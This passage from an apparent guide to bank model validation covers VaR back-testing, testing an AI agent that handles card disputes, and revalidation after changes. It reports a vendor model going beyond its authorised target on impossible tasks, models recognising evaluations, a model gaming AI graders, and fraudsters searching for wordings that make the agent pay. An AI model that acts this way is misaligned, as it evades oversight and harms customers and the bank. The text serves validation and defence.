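**Ongoing monitoring** starts when the bank begins to use the model. In SR 11-7, it included checking that the input data were still accurate, checking that only approved people could alter the code, and comparing the model with alternatives. A well-designed score with a good record can still fail ongoing monitoring, for example because a credit bureau has redefined a data field.

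### A back-test of value-at-risk

Back-testing is outcomes analysis on past predictions, and value-at-risk (VaR) offers the clearest example. If a bank's 99% one-day VaR is correct, its trading loss exceeds the figure on 1% of days. Over a year of 250 trading days, the expected number of such days, called exceptions, is:

250 × 0.01 = 2.5

The actual number varies by luck. If the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is:

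P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the results shows that a correct model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years, and ten or more in about 0.03%. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would therefore reject about one correct model in nine.

A more lenient threshold lets bad models through. The Basel Committee, the international body of central banks and supervisors, sets standards for bank capital. Its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sets out both kinds of error, accepting bad models and rejecting good ones. The table below uses figures from the guidance. "Coverage" is the share of days on which the loss stays within the model's estimate.

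| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Chance of five or more | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 56.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 87.2% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 99.5% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should, but a threshold of five exceptions misses it in 44% of years, and a threshold of ten misses it in 97%. No single threshold rarely rejects accurate models and also rarely accepts inaccurate ones, so the Basel Committee uses three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber for five to nine, and red for ten or more. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) called the middle zone yellow, and many people still do.

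The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets a capital multiplier for each zone. In the green zone, the bank multiplies its modelled risk figure by 1.5 to get its capital requirement. In the amber zone, the multiplier rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine, and in the red zone it is 2.00. If the modelled figure is $100 million, the fifth exception raises the capital requirement by $20 million. Supervisors may also stop a bank in the red zone from using the model.

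Even here, the bank has to decide carefully what to count as an outcome. Fees and trades made during the day affect the actual profit or loss but have nothing to do with the positions the model measured the night before, and steady fee income can hide a bad model. Banks therefore count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had with unchanged positions, and use the higher count. A day with missing data counts as an exception. The bank also has to explain each exception in writing, which helps because the formula assumes that days are independent, and five exceptions in one week of market panic may all have the same cause.

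### Judging the design of an agent on a rented model

Validators can examine most of the dispute agent's design, because the bank wrote the instructions and chose the tools, permissions and memory. They can find some serious faults just by reading. For example, the instructions may tell the agent to refer a customer's third claim in 90 days to an employee, while the lookup tool returns only 60 days of claims. The agent would then miss some third claims, however good its base model was.

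The base model is much harder to judge, because the vendor keeps its training data and methods private. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies allow for this in SR 26-2, but they still consider it sound practice to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. A bank that rents a language model can learn something about its performance but very little about its design or development data.

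The best evidence available is usually the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of prompt injection, obedience to restrictions, and behaviour in realistic work environments, along with outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. A validator would want all of these, but they cover the model in general, not how it applies a bank's dispute policy.

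The bank also needs to know whether the vendor tested the same configuration that the bank rents. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that ran on the same underlying model. It found that every variant with full production safeguards always refused its screening-evasion requests, while the early variant without some of those safeguards rarely did.

Validators can partly make up for the missing design information with a form of sensitivity analysis. For example, they can write 500 claims, each in a polite and an angry version with identical facts, and count how often the agent's decision changes. They also run the polite version twice, since the agent may answer the same claim differently. If the decision changes in 2% of identical pairs and 9% of reworded ones, tone seems to affect decisions when it shouldn't. Changing only the customers' names may also reveal unfair treatment. These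 tests show how the agent behaves but not why, so validators can infer less from them about unfamiliar claims than they could from a good theory.

### What counts as a correct action

The dispute agent makes no forecast that the bank can compare with events, so somebody has to define a correct action. The bank's final decision on a dispute is an imperfect standard because it can depend on facts that emerge after the agent acts. For example, the agent may correctly follow bank policy in giving a provisional credit to a customer who truthfully says she doesn't recognise a charge, and the customer may learn three weeks later that her son made the purchase.

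A better standard is what a well-trained employee would have done under the bank's policy with the same information. But employees sometimes disagree. If two of them decide the same 500 claims separately and differ on 40 (8%), an agent that differs from one of them on 5% may be as good as either. The bank has to resolve those 40 cases, and perhaps rewrite the policy, before it can measure the agent's errors precisely.

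An action also has several parts, so the agent can credit the right amount but send the customer a message with the wrong deadline. It can also do too much, such as paying a false claim, or too little, such as needlessly referring a good one, and a single accuracy figure does not separate these errors.

Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this sort of problem in τ-bench, a widely used public test of agents on customer-service tasks. It counted empty responses as successes on tasks where the right action was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing passed them. A bank would have the same problem if its test set included many claims the agent should not pay, because an agent that had crashed would get those right.

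Validators should take the result from the bank's systems, not from the agent's own account of its work. AI developers also check for misleading accounts. OpenAI lists a test with a broken search tool among the deception tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. The dispute agent is supposed to refer a claim to an employee when no fraud score is available. To test that, validators can switch off the fraud-score service and check the payment log instead of relying on the agent's notes.

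### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose the validators run n claims and find no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 such trials. If one trial fails, the bank needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

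The same arithmetic applies to vendors' results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. This is a large improvement whatever the number of trials, but zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a true rate of 0.3%. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

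If an employee needs two minutes to mark each of 30,000 claims, the marking takes 1,000 hours, or about 25 weeks for one person. The example policy allows eight weeks for a full validation. Running the agent in "shadow mode" before launch takes less staff time. The agent reads each claim and proposes an action, software records the proposal without paying anything, and employees decide the claims as usual. At 400 claims a day, the bank has 30,000 of the agent's proposals to compare with employees' decisions after 75 days, all on real claims.

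Many agents don't need that much evidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the dispute agent's rate of wrong payments is probably below 1 in 1,000. At 400 claims a day and $500 a claim, that is an average loss of at most $200 a day. A modest test is enough here because the payment software limits the dollar amount. No such limit applies to showing a customer someone else's transactions, so the bank does better to block the agent's access to other accounts than to try to prove by testing that it never looks at them.

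Running the same claims again and again doesn't satisfy the formula. Imagine that the validators have 300 claims and run each 100 times, for 30,000 clean runs. If the agent always fails on one rare type of claim that makes up 1 in 1,000 of real cases, the chance that none of the 300 is of that type is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

About three times in four, the validators would see no failures and conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000, when it was actually 1 in 1,000.

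### Variation between runs

Repeated runs do show whether the agent treats the same claim consistently. If it handles a claim correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it does so in all of eight runs is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The τ-bench paper (Yao et al., 2024) reported this stricter measure alongside the average. GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks. Models have improved a lot since, so the figures are out of date, but the gap between the two measures is still worth checking.

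For a bank, inconsistency is partly a fairness problem, because two customers with the same facts should get the same answer. It also gives people a reason to try again. A false claim with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 27% chance of being paid within three attempts, unless other software detects the repeats.

### AI models as graders

Testers often use a second AI model as the grader when they have thousands of runs to mark. The grader compares the record of each run with written criteria. Grading then takes only hours, but the grader makes mistakes, and these matter most when the agent being tested rarely fails.

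Say the agent gets 100 of 10,000 test claims wrong. The grader catches 90 of the errors but also flags 2% of the 9,900 correct decisions, or 198. It reports 288 errors, nearly three times the real number. If people have marked a sample of cases and measured the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate, the bank can correct for this:

True rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

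(0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

The correction assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new agent as it did on the sample. That may not hold if the agent's base model has learned to produce work that graders like. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers the model very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but the risk is easy to see in the dispute agent. A confident, well-organised explanation for a wrong payment might satisfy a grader that reads only the explanation. The grader should also see the account records, and people should mark a new sample whenever the agent or the grader changes.

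A grader built on the same base model as the agent may also share its blind spots. If the model misreads a certain kind of merchant name, it will probably misread it again when grading. The grader therefore needs its own inventory entry and some validation.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on the agent behaving in a test as it would with real customers. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the people in the study and 50% for guessing.

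OpenAI has examined newer models for the same ability. In its September 2026 update to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI advised readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. It also used the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. Researchers can count only what the model writes down, so a low count doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the test.

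An agent can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and a routine refund claim offers fewer clues that it is a test than an invented scenario about sabotage. There is no public evidence that a bank's agent has paid claims differently under test. But a bank can easily make its tests recognisable, for example by using a customer called Test User 7 whose purchases are all in round dollar amounts. If the agent is more careful with such customers, the bank learns little about how it treats real customers, even from 30,000 clean trials.

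Shadow mode largely avoids this problem because the claims are real. After launch, validators can also mix a few realistic test claims into the live queue. They can compare the error rate in formal tests with the rate among live claims that employees recheck. A clear gap would be a reason to distrust the formal tests, though it could mean that those tests used easier claims.

### How banks say they test

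Banks publish little about how they validate generative AI, and less about the results. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026), a feature in the trade publication Risk.net, describes banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots.

The most detailed public accounts come from people who have run bank validation. Agus Sudjianto headed model risk at Wells Fargo before joining H2O.ai, which sells AI software. He and colleagues set out a method in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024), mainly for systems that answer questions from a bank's documents. Software sorts the documents by topic, draws test questions from every topic, including rare ones, and scores the system's answers. People rate a sample of the answers, and the validators adjust the software's scores to agree with those ratings and measure the remaining uncertainty. Finally,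 they reword questions, add hostile ones and look for topics where the system does badly.

Much of this would work for the dispute agent. Validators could sort claims by merchant, amount and type of complaint, and make sure each group had enough tests. But the method scores text, and an agent also takes actions, so a bank would have to add tests in which a tool fails, returns the wrong customer's record or takes too long, and then check what happened to the money.

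### Monitoring with three zones

The Basel zones can be adapted directly to the dispute agent. Employees recheck 50 of its claims a week, which makes 250 in five weeks, the same number as the trading days in the VaR test. If the bank tolerates an error rate of 1%, the probabilities are the same too:

| Errors in 250 rechecked claims | Zone | What the bank might do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | Carry on |
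| 5 to 9 | Amber | Read every error, look for a common cause and recheck 200 claims a week |
| 10 or more | Red | Require an employee's approval for each credit until validators have found the fault |

The Basel rule on missing data is also worth copying. If an employee can't recheck a claim because the record is incomplete, the bank counts the claim as an error, which gives the agent's owner a reason to keep complete records.

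As in the VaR test, the zones can miss a real increase in errors. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the count stays green 44% of the time. The zones are also unsuitable for rare but serious faults, such as a message that reveals another customer's address, where a single case should stop the agent. Morrison Foerster reports that under the OCC's examiner framework, monitoring may cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm.

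### Adapting scope, frequency and independence

The OCC framework lets a bank adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work on AI, but the reasons Morrison Foerster lists for doing so don't all support changes in the same direction.

Validation needs to be more independent when the consequences are serious, as the OCC suggests. When an agent's outputs vary, validators need to check more claims and repeat their test runs. If the base model is private, validation relies more on testing its behaviour than on studying its design. Agents that change rapidly need more frequent testing, which makes independence harder to maintain. If the team edits the agent's instructions every week, a separate group of validators can't spend eight weeks on each version, so the developers will end up running most of the tests.

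Validators can keep some independence by writing the test claims, deciding the correct answers and controlling who can see them. The developers can then run the tests as often as they like, but they see only a score and a few example failures. The validators regularly replace some of the claims, because a team that sees its score every week will gradually fit the agent to the test. This arrangement would be easy to defend under SR 11-7's standard of actions and outcomes, although neither SR 11-7 nor the examiner framework prescribes it.

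### Validating the use and not the base model

Some people object that no one can validate a general-purpose system at all. A credit-scoring model takes a dozen inputs and returns a number, but a language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so no set of tests covers more than a tiny part of what it might do.

This is true of the base model, but the bank has to validate only one use of it. The dispute agent handles only claims about personal cards, and its tools allow only a few actions on them. The model's ability to write poetry or give legal advice is irrelevant. Banks have long approved models for specific uses, which is why a score validated for card applicants needs further work before the bank uses it for small firms. Narrower permissions also leave validators with fewer kinds of harm to test for.

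The answer is good, but it works better for payments than for messages. No software limit constrains the agent's messages the way the $500 limit constrains its payments. The agent might wrongly tell a customer that she has missed a deadline, and she might then drop a valid claim. The bank can restrict the agent to approved templates for anything about legal rights, which would make some letters clumsy, or it can accept that it has tested only a sample of what the agent might write.

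Limiting what the agent is used for also doesn't limit what people can send it. The formula 3/n applies only when claims arrive as they did in the test, and a fraudster doesn't pick claims at random. He can try hundreds of wordings until one makes the agent pay, then use it on every account he controls. A failure that occurs once in 30,000 ordinary claims could then occur in every claim he files. Validators should therefore have skilled people and other AI models attack the agent before launch. They should treat a failed attack as weaker evidence than a random sample with no failures, because the next attacker may be better. The payment limit still holds each fraudulent payment to $500, but until the bank adds its daily cap, the payment software doesn't limit how many the fraudster can collect.

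## Changes and revalidation

Validators test a model as it stands. If the model or something around it later changes, the bank is relying on tests of outdated conditions. The bank has to decide which changes call for new tests, and whether it can finish those tests before the next change.

### Four ways a validation goes out of date

| What changes | Example with a credit score | How the bank finds out |
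|---|---|---|
| The model | Developers refit the score to newer records | The developers report it, or the version number changes |
| Its inputs | A credit bureau stops reporting small medical debts | The bureau announces it, or the bank notices a jump in the data |
| The world | In a recession, borrowers with the same record default more often | Defaults exceed the forecast, months later |
| Its use | The bank starts using a card score for car loans | Somebody asks the car-loan department |

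A bank that controls changes only to its own code will catch the first event and miss the other three. A change in the world takes the longest to detect. If the bank counts a borrower as in default after 90 days without payment, errors in a score that became inaccurate in January will first appear in the default figures in April. A new use is easy to discover, but only if someone asks about it.

### From a yearly review to no fixed interval

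SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year. In this review, which was smaller than a full validation, the reviewer checked whether the model still worked as intended and whether the existing validation was enough, and could confirm the earlier work. The guidance also called for banks to validate material changes, and it described repeating the full validation at a fixed interval as good practice.

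The Federal Reserve and the other agencies set no interval for validation in SR 26-2. They let the timing depend on several things, including how often and how much a model changes, and they no longer say separately that banks should validate material changes. The consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* that the guidance lets banks design a framework that suits their size, complexity and model risks. A bank can therefore keep its yearly reviews. The OCC had already told community banks in *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025) that its guidance did not require annual validation, and that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validated if the bank had chosen the frequency reasonably.

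Many yearly reviews were probably a waste of time, since reviewers find little when the model and its market are stable. But scheduled reviews happen even when nobody has noticed a change, so they can help catch slow changes in the world and unreported new uses. A bank that drops them needs another way to catch these.

Under SR 26-2, when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, sound practice also includes considering extra analysis of the new use and reviewing whether existing controls are enough. Under the same guidance, a bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is finished should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people who rely on the model about them, and choose controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

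Although the guidance excludes agents, the second provision suits them well. Suppose the vendor of the dispute agent's base model fixes a security hole and the bank can't safely wait eight weeks. It could switch to the new version at once and, until the validators finish, cut the credit limit from $500 to $100 and recheck 200 claims a week instead of 50.

### The EU's thresholds for credit models

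Neither US text defines how big a change must be to count as material. The EU sets numerical thresholds for the models that large banks use to set their capital for loans. A bank multiplies each loan by a weight that reflects its risk, and must hold capital of at least 8% of the total, called risk-weighted assets. With permission, it can calculate the weights from its own models, so a model change that lowers them saves the bank money.

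Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014), a bank sorts every change into one of three categories:

- **Prior approval**, if the change lowers the group's total risk-weighted assets for credit by 1.5%, or those covered by the model by 15%.
- **Two months' prior notice**, if it lowers those covered by the model by at least 5%. The supervisor can use the two months to object.
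- **Later notice**, at least once a year, for everything else.

Annexes to the regulation also list types of change that need approval or prior notice whatever their size.

Suppose a bank has €200 billion of risk-weighted assets, €10 billion of which come from its small-business model. If a change to the model lowers the €10 billion by €400 million, the bank only has to report it afterwards. At €500 million, the bank must give two months' notice before making the change, and at €1.5 billion it must wait for approval. If the same bank has a mortgage model covering €80 billion, a change that lowers that amount by €3 billion also needs approval, because the reduction is 1.5% of the bank's total, even though it is only 3.75% of what the model covers.

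The regulation also prohibits a bank from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. If the bank is unsure which category a change falls into, it must choose the strictest one that might apply.

The percentage thresholds apply only to decreases in the capital requirement. That makes sense for capital, since a bank already has reasons to scrutinize a change that raises its requirement. It would be a poor rule for the dispute agent, because a change might make the agent refuse honest claims, which would save the bank money but harm customers. The bank should therefore set thresholds for both increases and decreases.

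### Fewer approvals, with the benefit held back

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, proposed a revision on 30 March 2026. Its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) reported that the number of material changes had strained supervisors and caused undue delays, which held up improvements to models. Thiele's *Less & Faster IRB Model Changes*, a consultant's blog post, says approvals took 12 to 18 months or more but gives no source.

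The draft, which needs the European Commission's endorsement, keeps the thresholds and shortens the list of changes that need approval regardless of size. Adding a risk factor to a model would usually need only prior notice. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would still need approval, because the new model is harder to explain and challenge.

The EBA also added a separate test for new uses. A bank would need approval to extend a model to more loans if those loans' risk-weighted assets came to 15% or more of those the model already covered. It would also need approval for a smaller extension unless it could show that the model's data represented the new loans. A bank would have to tell its supervisor before making its own validation tests more lenient, but could report stricter tests afterwards.

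The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, also announced a change on the same day. Since 1 October 2026, a bank can generally start using a materially changed model soon after it submits a complete application, provided its own control function credibly confirms that the model complies (ECB, 2026). Until inspectors have examined the new model on site, the bank's risk weights can't fall below 98% of the current ones. If a new model would cut risk-weighted assets from €10 billion to €8 billion, the bank must still count at least €9.8 billion.

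This arrangement is clever because the bank gets the improved model without a long wait but gains almost nothing from a model that is wrong in its favour. The ECB can still insist on inspecting first in sensitive cases. More than 90% of its 74 on-site model investigations in 2025 came from banks' requests for new models or material changes, and the ECB wants its inspectors to spend more time where they see the most risk. The new process has run for only two months, so there is no evidence yet on whether banks' own confirmations are reliable.

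### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model, January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its London traders built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called the trader behind the position the "London Whale". The position lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

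In January 2012 these trades pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit of $125 million. Managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million "in anticipation of lower VaR" from a new model, according to the bank's 2012 *CIO Task Force Update*. The bank's independent Model Review Group approved that model in late January, and the investment office's reported VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders hadn't sold anything to reduce it.

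The bank published a fuller account in January 2013, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*. The man who built the model had never built a VaR model. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with data copied by hand from one to the next. The reviewers called this process error-prone but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. The office never finished doing so, and the reviewers didn't follow up. The reviewers, under pressure to finish quickly, had also required only limited back-testing.

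One of the spreadsheets measured how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every movement calculated this way. For a rise from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force concluded that the error probably lowered the VaR, but couldn't establish by how much.

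Senate investigators found that the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first quarter, and that the bank failed to lower the limit to match the new model. The limit had been set for the old model's figures, so it allowed far more risk under the new one. The bank abandoned the new model in May. It had reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the investment office, compared with $129 million under the old model.

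JPMorgan had the control that SR 11-7 calls for, an independent review of a material change before use. It failed because managers had already raised the limit, assuming the review would succeed, and because the reviewers accepted a promise to fix known faults later. The bank's supervisor, the OCC, didn't stop the change either. According to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going*, the bank's reports to the OCC showed hundreds of breaches of its risk limits, and an OCC official later agreed at a Senate hearing that the new risk measure should have been a red flag.

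The model didn't cause the loss by itself. The office also ignored repeated breaches of other risk limits, so it might well have ignored a correct VaR figure. But the new model ended the breach that the whole bank could see.

The bank also told the Securities and Exchange Commission that no model change had occurred within the meaning of the disclosure rules, because it had reversed an "interim change" before filing its May report, according to the press report quoted in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. An agent's owner could make the same argument about instructions that the team edited on Monday and restored on Friday. The inventory should therefore keep every version that ran, however briefly.

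### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumptions, April 2022

Silicon Valley Bank held long-term bonds and funded them with deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. The bank used a model to estimate how much a rise would reduce its economic value, and its policy set a limit on the reduction. According to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its supervision of SVB, the bank had breached its long-term limits on and off since 2017.

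The result depended heavily on an assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank at a low rate of interest. Economists measure this with "duration", roughly the number of years before money comes due or its interest rate resets. A rise in rates changes the value of bonds or deposits by approximately:

Change in value ≈ amount × duration × rise in rates

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds with a duration of five years, and rates rise by two percentage points. The bonds lose about $10 billion. The bank also has $100 billion of deposits, a cheap source of funding that becomes more valuable when rates rise. If the bank assumes the deposits have a duration of one year, they offset about $2 billion of the loss, leaving a net loss of $8 billion. If it assumes three years, they offset $6 billion, leaving $4 billion. If the limit on the net loss is $5 billion, changing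 the assumption from one year to three removes the breach, even though the bank's bonds and deposits haven't changed.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, when it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits based on a consultant's deposit study and its own analysis. The Federal Reserve's reviewers considered the change poorly supported because the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and rates were rising fast, which tends to shorten deposits' duration. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next morning.

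The limit detected the risk, but it applied to the model's output, which the bank could lower by changing an assumption. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of the rest of 2022. In November, seven months after the change and four months before the failure, Federal Reserve examiners told the bank that its interest-rate simulations were unreliable. Better modelling would have left the breach on record, though it wouldn't have made the bonds safe, and managers would have had to explain why they were doing nothing about the breach.

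Both banks changed a model while it was showing a breach, and both changes made the breach go away. A bank could treat any such change as material, whatever its size. The Senate subcommittee similarly called for investigations of models that substantially lower reported risk. The bank could also run the old and new versions side by side for three months and apply the limit to the higher figure.

The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose employees find 12 errors in 250 rechecked claims, and the owner then proposes to stop counting a wrong deadline in a message as an error. The change might be sensible, but someone other than the owner should decide, and should recount the old claims under the new definition.

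### What can change in an agent

A value-at-risk model might change once or twice a year. An agent has more parts, and several departments and companies can change them.

| Part | A change to the dispute agent | Whether the bank sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The vendor releases a new version, or changes how it runs the old one | It usually sees a new version; it may not see changes in how the vendor runs the old one |
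| Instructions | The team rewrites the paragraph on subscriptions | Yes, if the bank stores every version |
| Tools | Account lookup starts to return pending payments as well as completed ones | Only if the tool's owner tells the agent's owner |
| Permissions | The credit limit rises from $500 to $5,000 | Yes, in the payment software |
| Memory | A mistaken note says that a customer approved all purchases from one shop | The notes are on record, but there are too many to read |
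| Connected systems and agents | Another department refits the fraud score | Only if the two inventory entries are linked |

An agent's memory is unusual because it changes whenever the agent works. Validators often start each test with no saved notes, while the live agent may have a year of notes about a frequent customer. Validators should run some tests with copies of real notes, and the bank can delete old notes it doesn't need.

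Changes in how a vendor runs a model are the hardest to see. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's systems made its Claude models give worse answers, but a customer checking the version name would have seen nothing wrong. The company reported in September that its systems had sent 16% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong kind of server in the worst hour.

The bank can't pass this risk to the vendor. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes guidance, proposed by the US agencies in September, under which banks would remain liable for the actions of suppliers carrying out regulated banking activities. The bank can still ask for a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes, though a small bank may have little power to get one from a large AI company.

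A change can affect privacy as well as accuracy. According to Morrison Foerster, under the OCC's examiner framework banks may reassess privacy when an AI system's model, provider, data or purpose changes. For example, a new vendor might improve the dispute agent's answers but keep customers' messages for longer.

### Eight weeks to validate, two weeks to change

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, about two months after it updated the system card for GPT-6 Astra. A bank that started an eight-week validation of the older model in September would have finished around when the newer one came out.

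Retirement dates put more pressure on a bank than releases do, because a bank can ignore a release. In its developer documentation, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. If the bank starts validating a replacement on the day of the notice, it finishes on day 56 and has four days left to fix any problems. Vendors often give more time. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 19 February 2026, 114 days after it told developers and just under a year after the model's release. A bank can also start testing a likely replacement before any notice.

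The bank's own changes may come faster still. Suppose validation takes eight weeks and the dispute agent changes materially every two:

| Week | Version in use | Latest version with a finished validation | Changes since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None; validators start on version 1 | – |
| 8 | 5 | 1; validators start on version 5 | 4 |
| 14 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 16 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

When the validators finish, the version in use is four changes ahead of the one they checked. The gap is smallest at this point, and it grows to seven changes before the next report arrives.

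Validating all 26 versions a year separately, at eight weeks of work each, would take 208 weeks of work. The bank with 20 validators has 900 weeks of validator time a year, so one agent would use nearly a quarter of it. The bank could instead save up its changes and release them every eight weeks. This works for improvements that can wait, but not for a security fix or a change in the law.

### Fixed versions

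Many vendors let a customer request one dated version of a model, so that a new release doesn't replace it automatically. The sample inventory record for the dispute agent requires this. It takes little effort and lets the bank choose when to change the base model.

Fixing the model version doesn't freeze the rest of the agent, and as Anthropic's faults showed, it doesn't completely freeze the base model's behaviour either. The bank can check for changes in that behaviour by sending the same 200 test claims every night and looking for a jump in the number of changed decisions. A fixed version also keeps its known weaknesses, including any sentence that criminals have learned to use against it. The vendor will eventually retire the version, so fixing it only postpones a change of model.

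### Automatic tests on every change

Software companies rerun a set of tests whenever somebody edits their code, and a bank can do the same using stored claims for which validators have already decided the right action. The tests take only hours because software can compare the payment log with the validators' answers.

The best comparison runs both versions on the same claims and counts only those where one was right and the other wrong. Suppose the bank runs 2,000 claims. The new version fails 12 that the old one got right, and gets 4 right that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 16 claims would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the chance of 12 or more going against the new version would be:

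[C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ ≈ 4%

That is a good reason to hold the change and read the 12 claims. With 26 changes a year, the bank should expect about one false alarm a year from this rule, which is worth accepting.

Small losses in accuracy are harder to catch. If each change adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, it affects only about two claims in 2,000, so each version looks fine compared with the one before it. After 26 such changes, an error rate of 1% has risen to 3.6%. The bank should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that validators fully checked. This applies the EU's ban on splitting changes to accidental splits as well as deliberate ones.

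Tests on stored claims also can't reveal a failure nobody has thought of. If the lookup tool changes but the tests still use a saved copy of its old output, every one will pass while the live agent makes mistakes.

### Changes approved in advance

Validators can also agree beforehand on what the owner may change without asking them. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the agency authorises the device with the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

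For the dispute agent, the plan might let the team correct wording, add examples to the instructions and lower the credit limit. It would not cover a new base model, a new tool, a higher limit, or any change to which claims go to an employee. Software can enforce much of this by blocking any change outside the plan that a validator hasn't approved.

The weakness is that a small edit to a language model's instructions can have a large effect. Suppose the team adds "be understanding with upset customers" to improve the tone of the agent's messages, and the agent starts paying more claims from people who write angrily. The plan permits this edit because it allows wording changes, so it needs limits on results too. For example, an edit could go live only if it changes fewer than 1% of decisions on the stored claims, beyond the usual variation between runs. Changes to a credit score are easier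 to control this way because a developer can calculate how a new weight will affect every past applicant.

### Monitoring that triggers a review or a stop

Monitoring is the only one of these remedies that can detect changes nobody knows about, including changes in the world. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC framework suggests that banks may adjust thresholds and escalation to factors such as a system's rate of change and expected variability.

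The dispute agent pays about 250 of 400 claims a day. If claims are independent, chance alone makes the daily number vary with a standard deviation of:

√(400 × 0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 9.7

A common rule is to set the alarm three standard deviations above the average, here 280 credits. If a faulty update makes the agent pay 75% of claims, it will issue about 300 credits a day, and the alarm will almost certainly go off on the first day. If the update raises the share only from 62.5% to 65%, the average will be 260 credits a day, and the daily chance of an alarm will be about 2%. The fault would go undetected for about seven weeks on average and could cost almost $250,000 if every extra credit were for the full $500. The bank would find it sooner by checking weekly totals. It also needs an alarm for unusually few credits, in case the agent starts refusing honest claims.

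To help identify the cause of an alarm, the bank can send a new version only 5% of claims at first and leave the rest to the old one. If both versions start paying more, something in the world or the inputs has changed. If only the new one does, the update is the likely cause. With 20 claims a day, this test detects only large differences, but it limits the damage from a bad update while the bank investigates.

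The response should depend on the size of the jump. At 280 credits, the duty manager might read a sample of claims, and at 320 the payment software might automatically withdraw the agent's access. The owner alone shouldn't be able to raise either threshold. Otherwise the bank would repeat the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where changing an assumption was easier than reducing the risk.

### A vendor update and a higher credit limit

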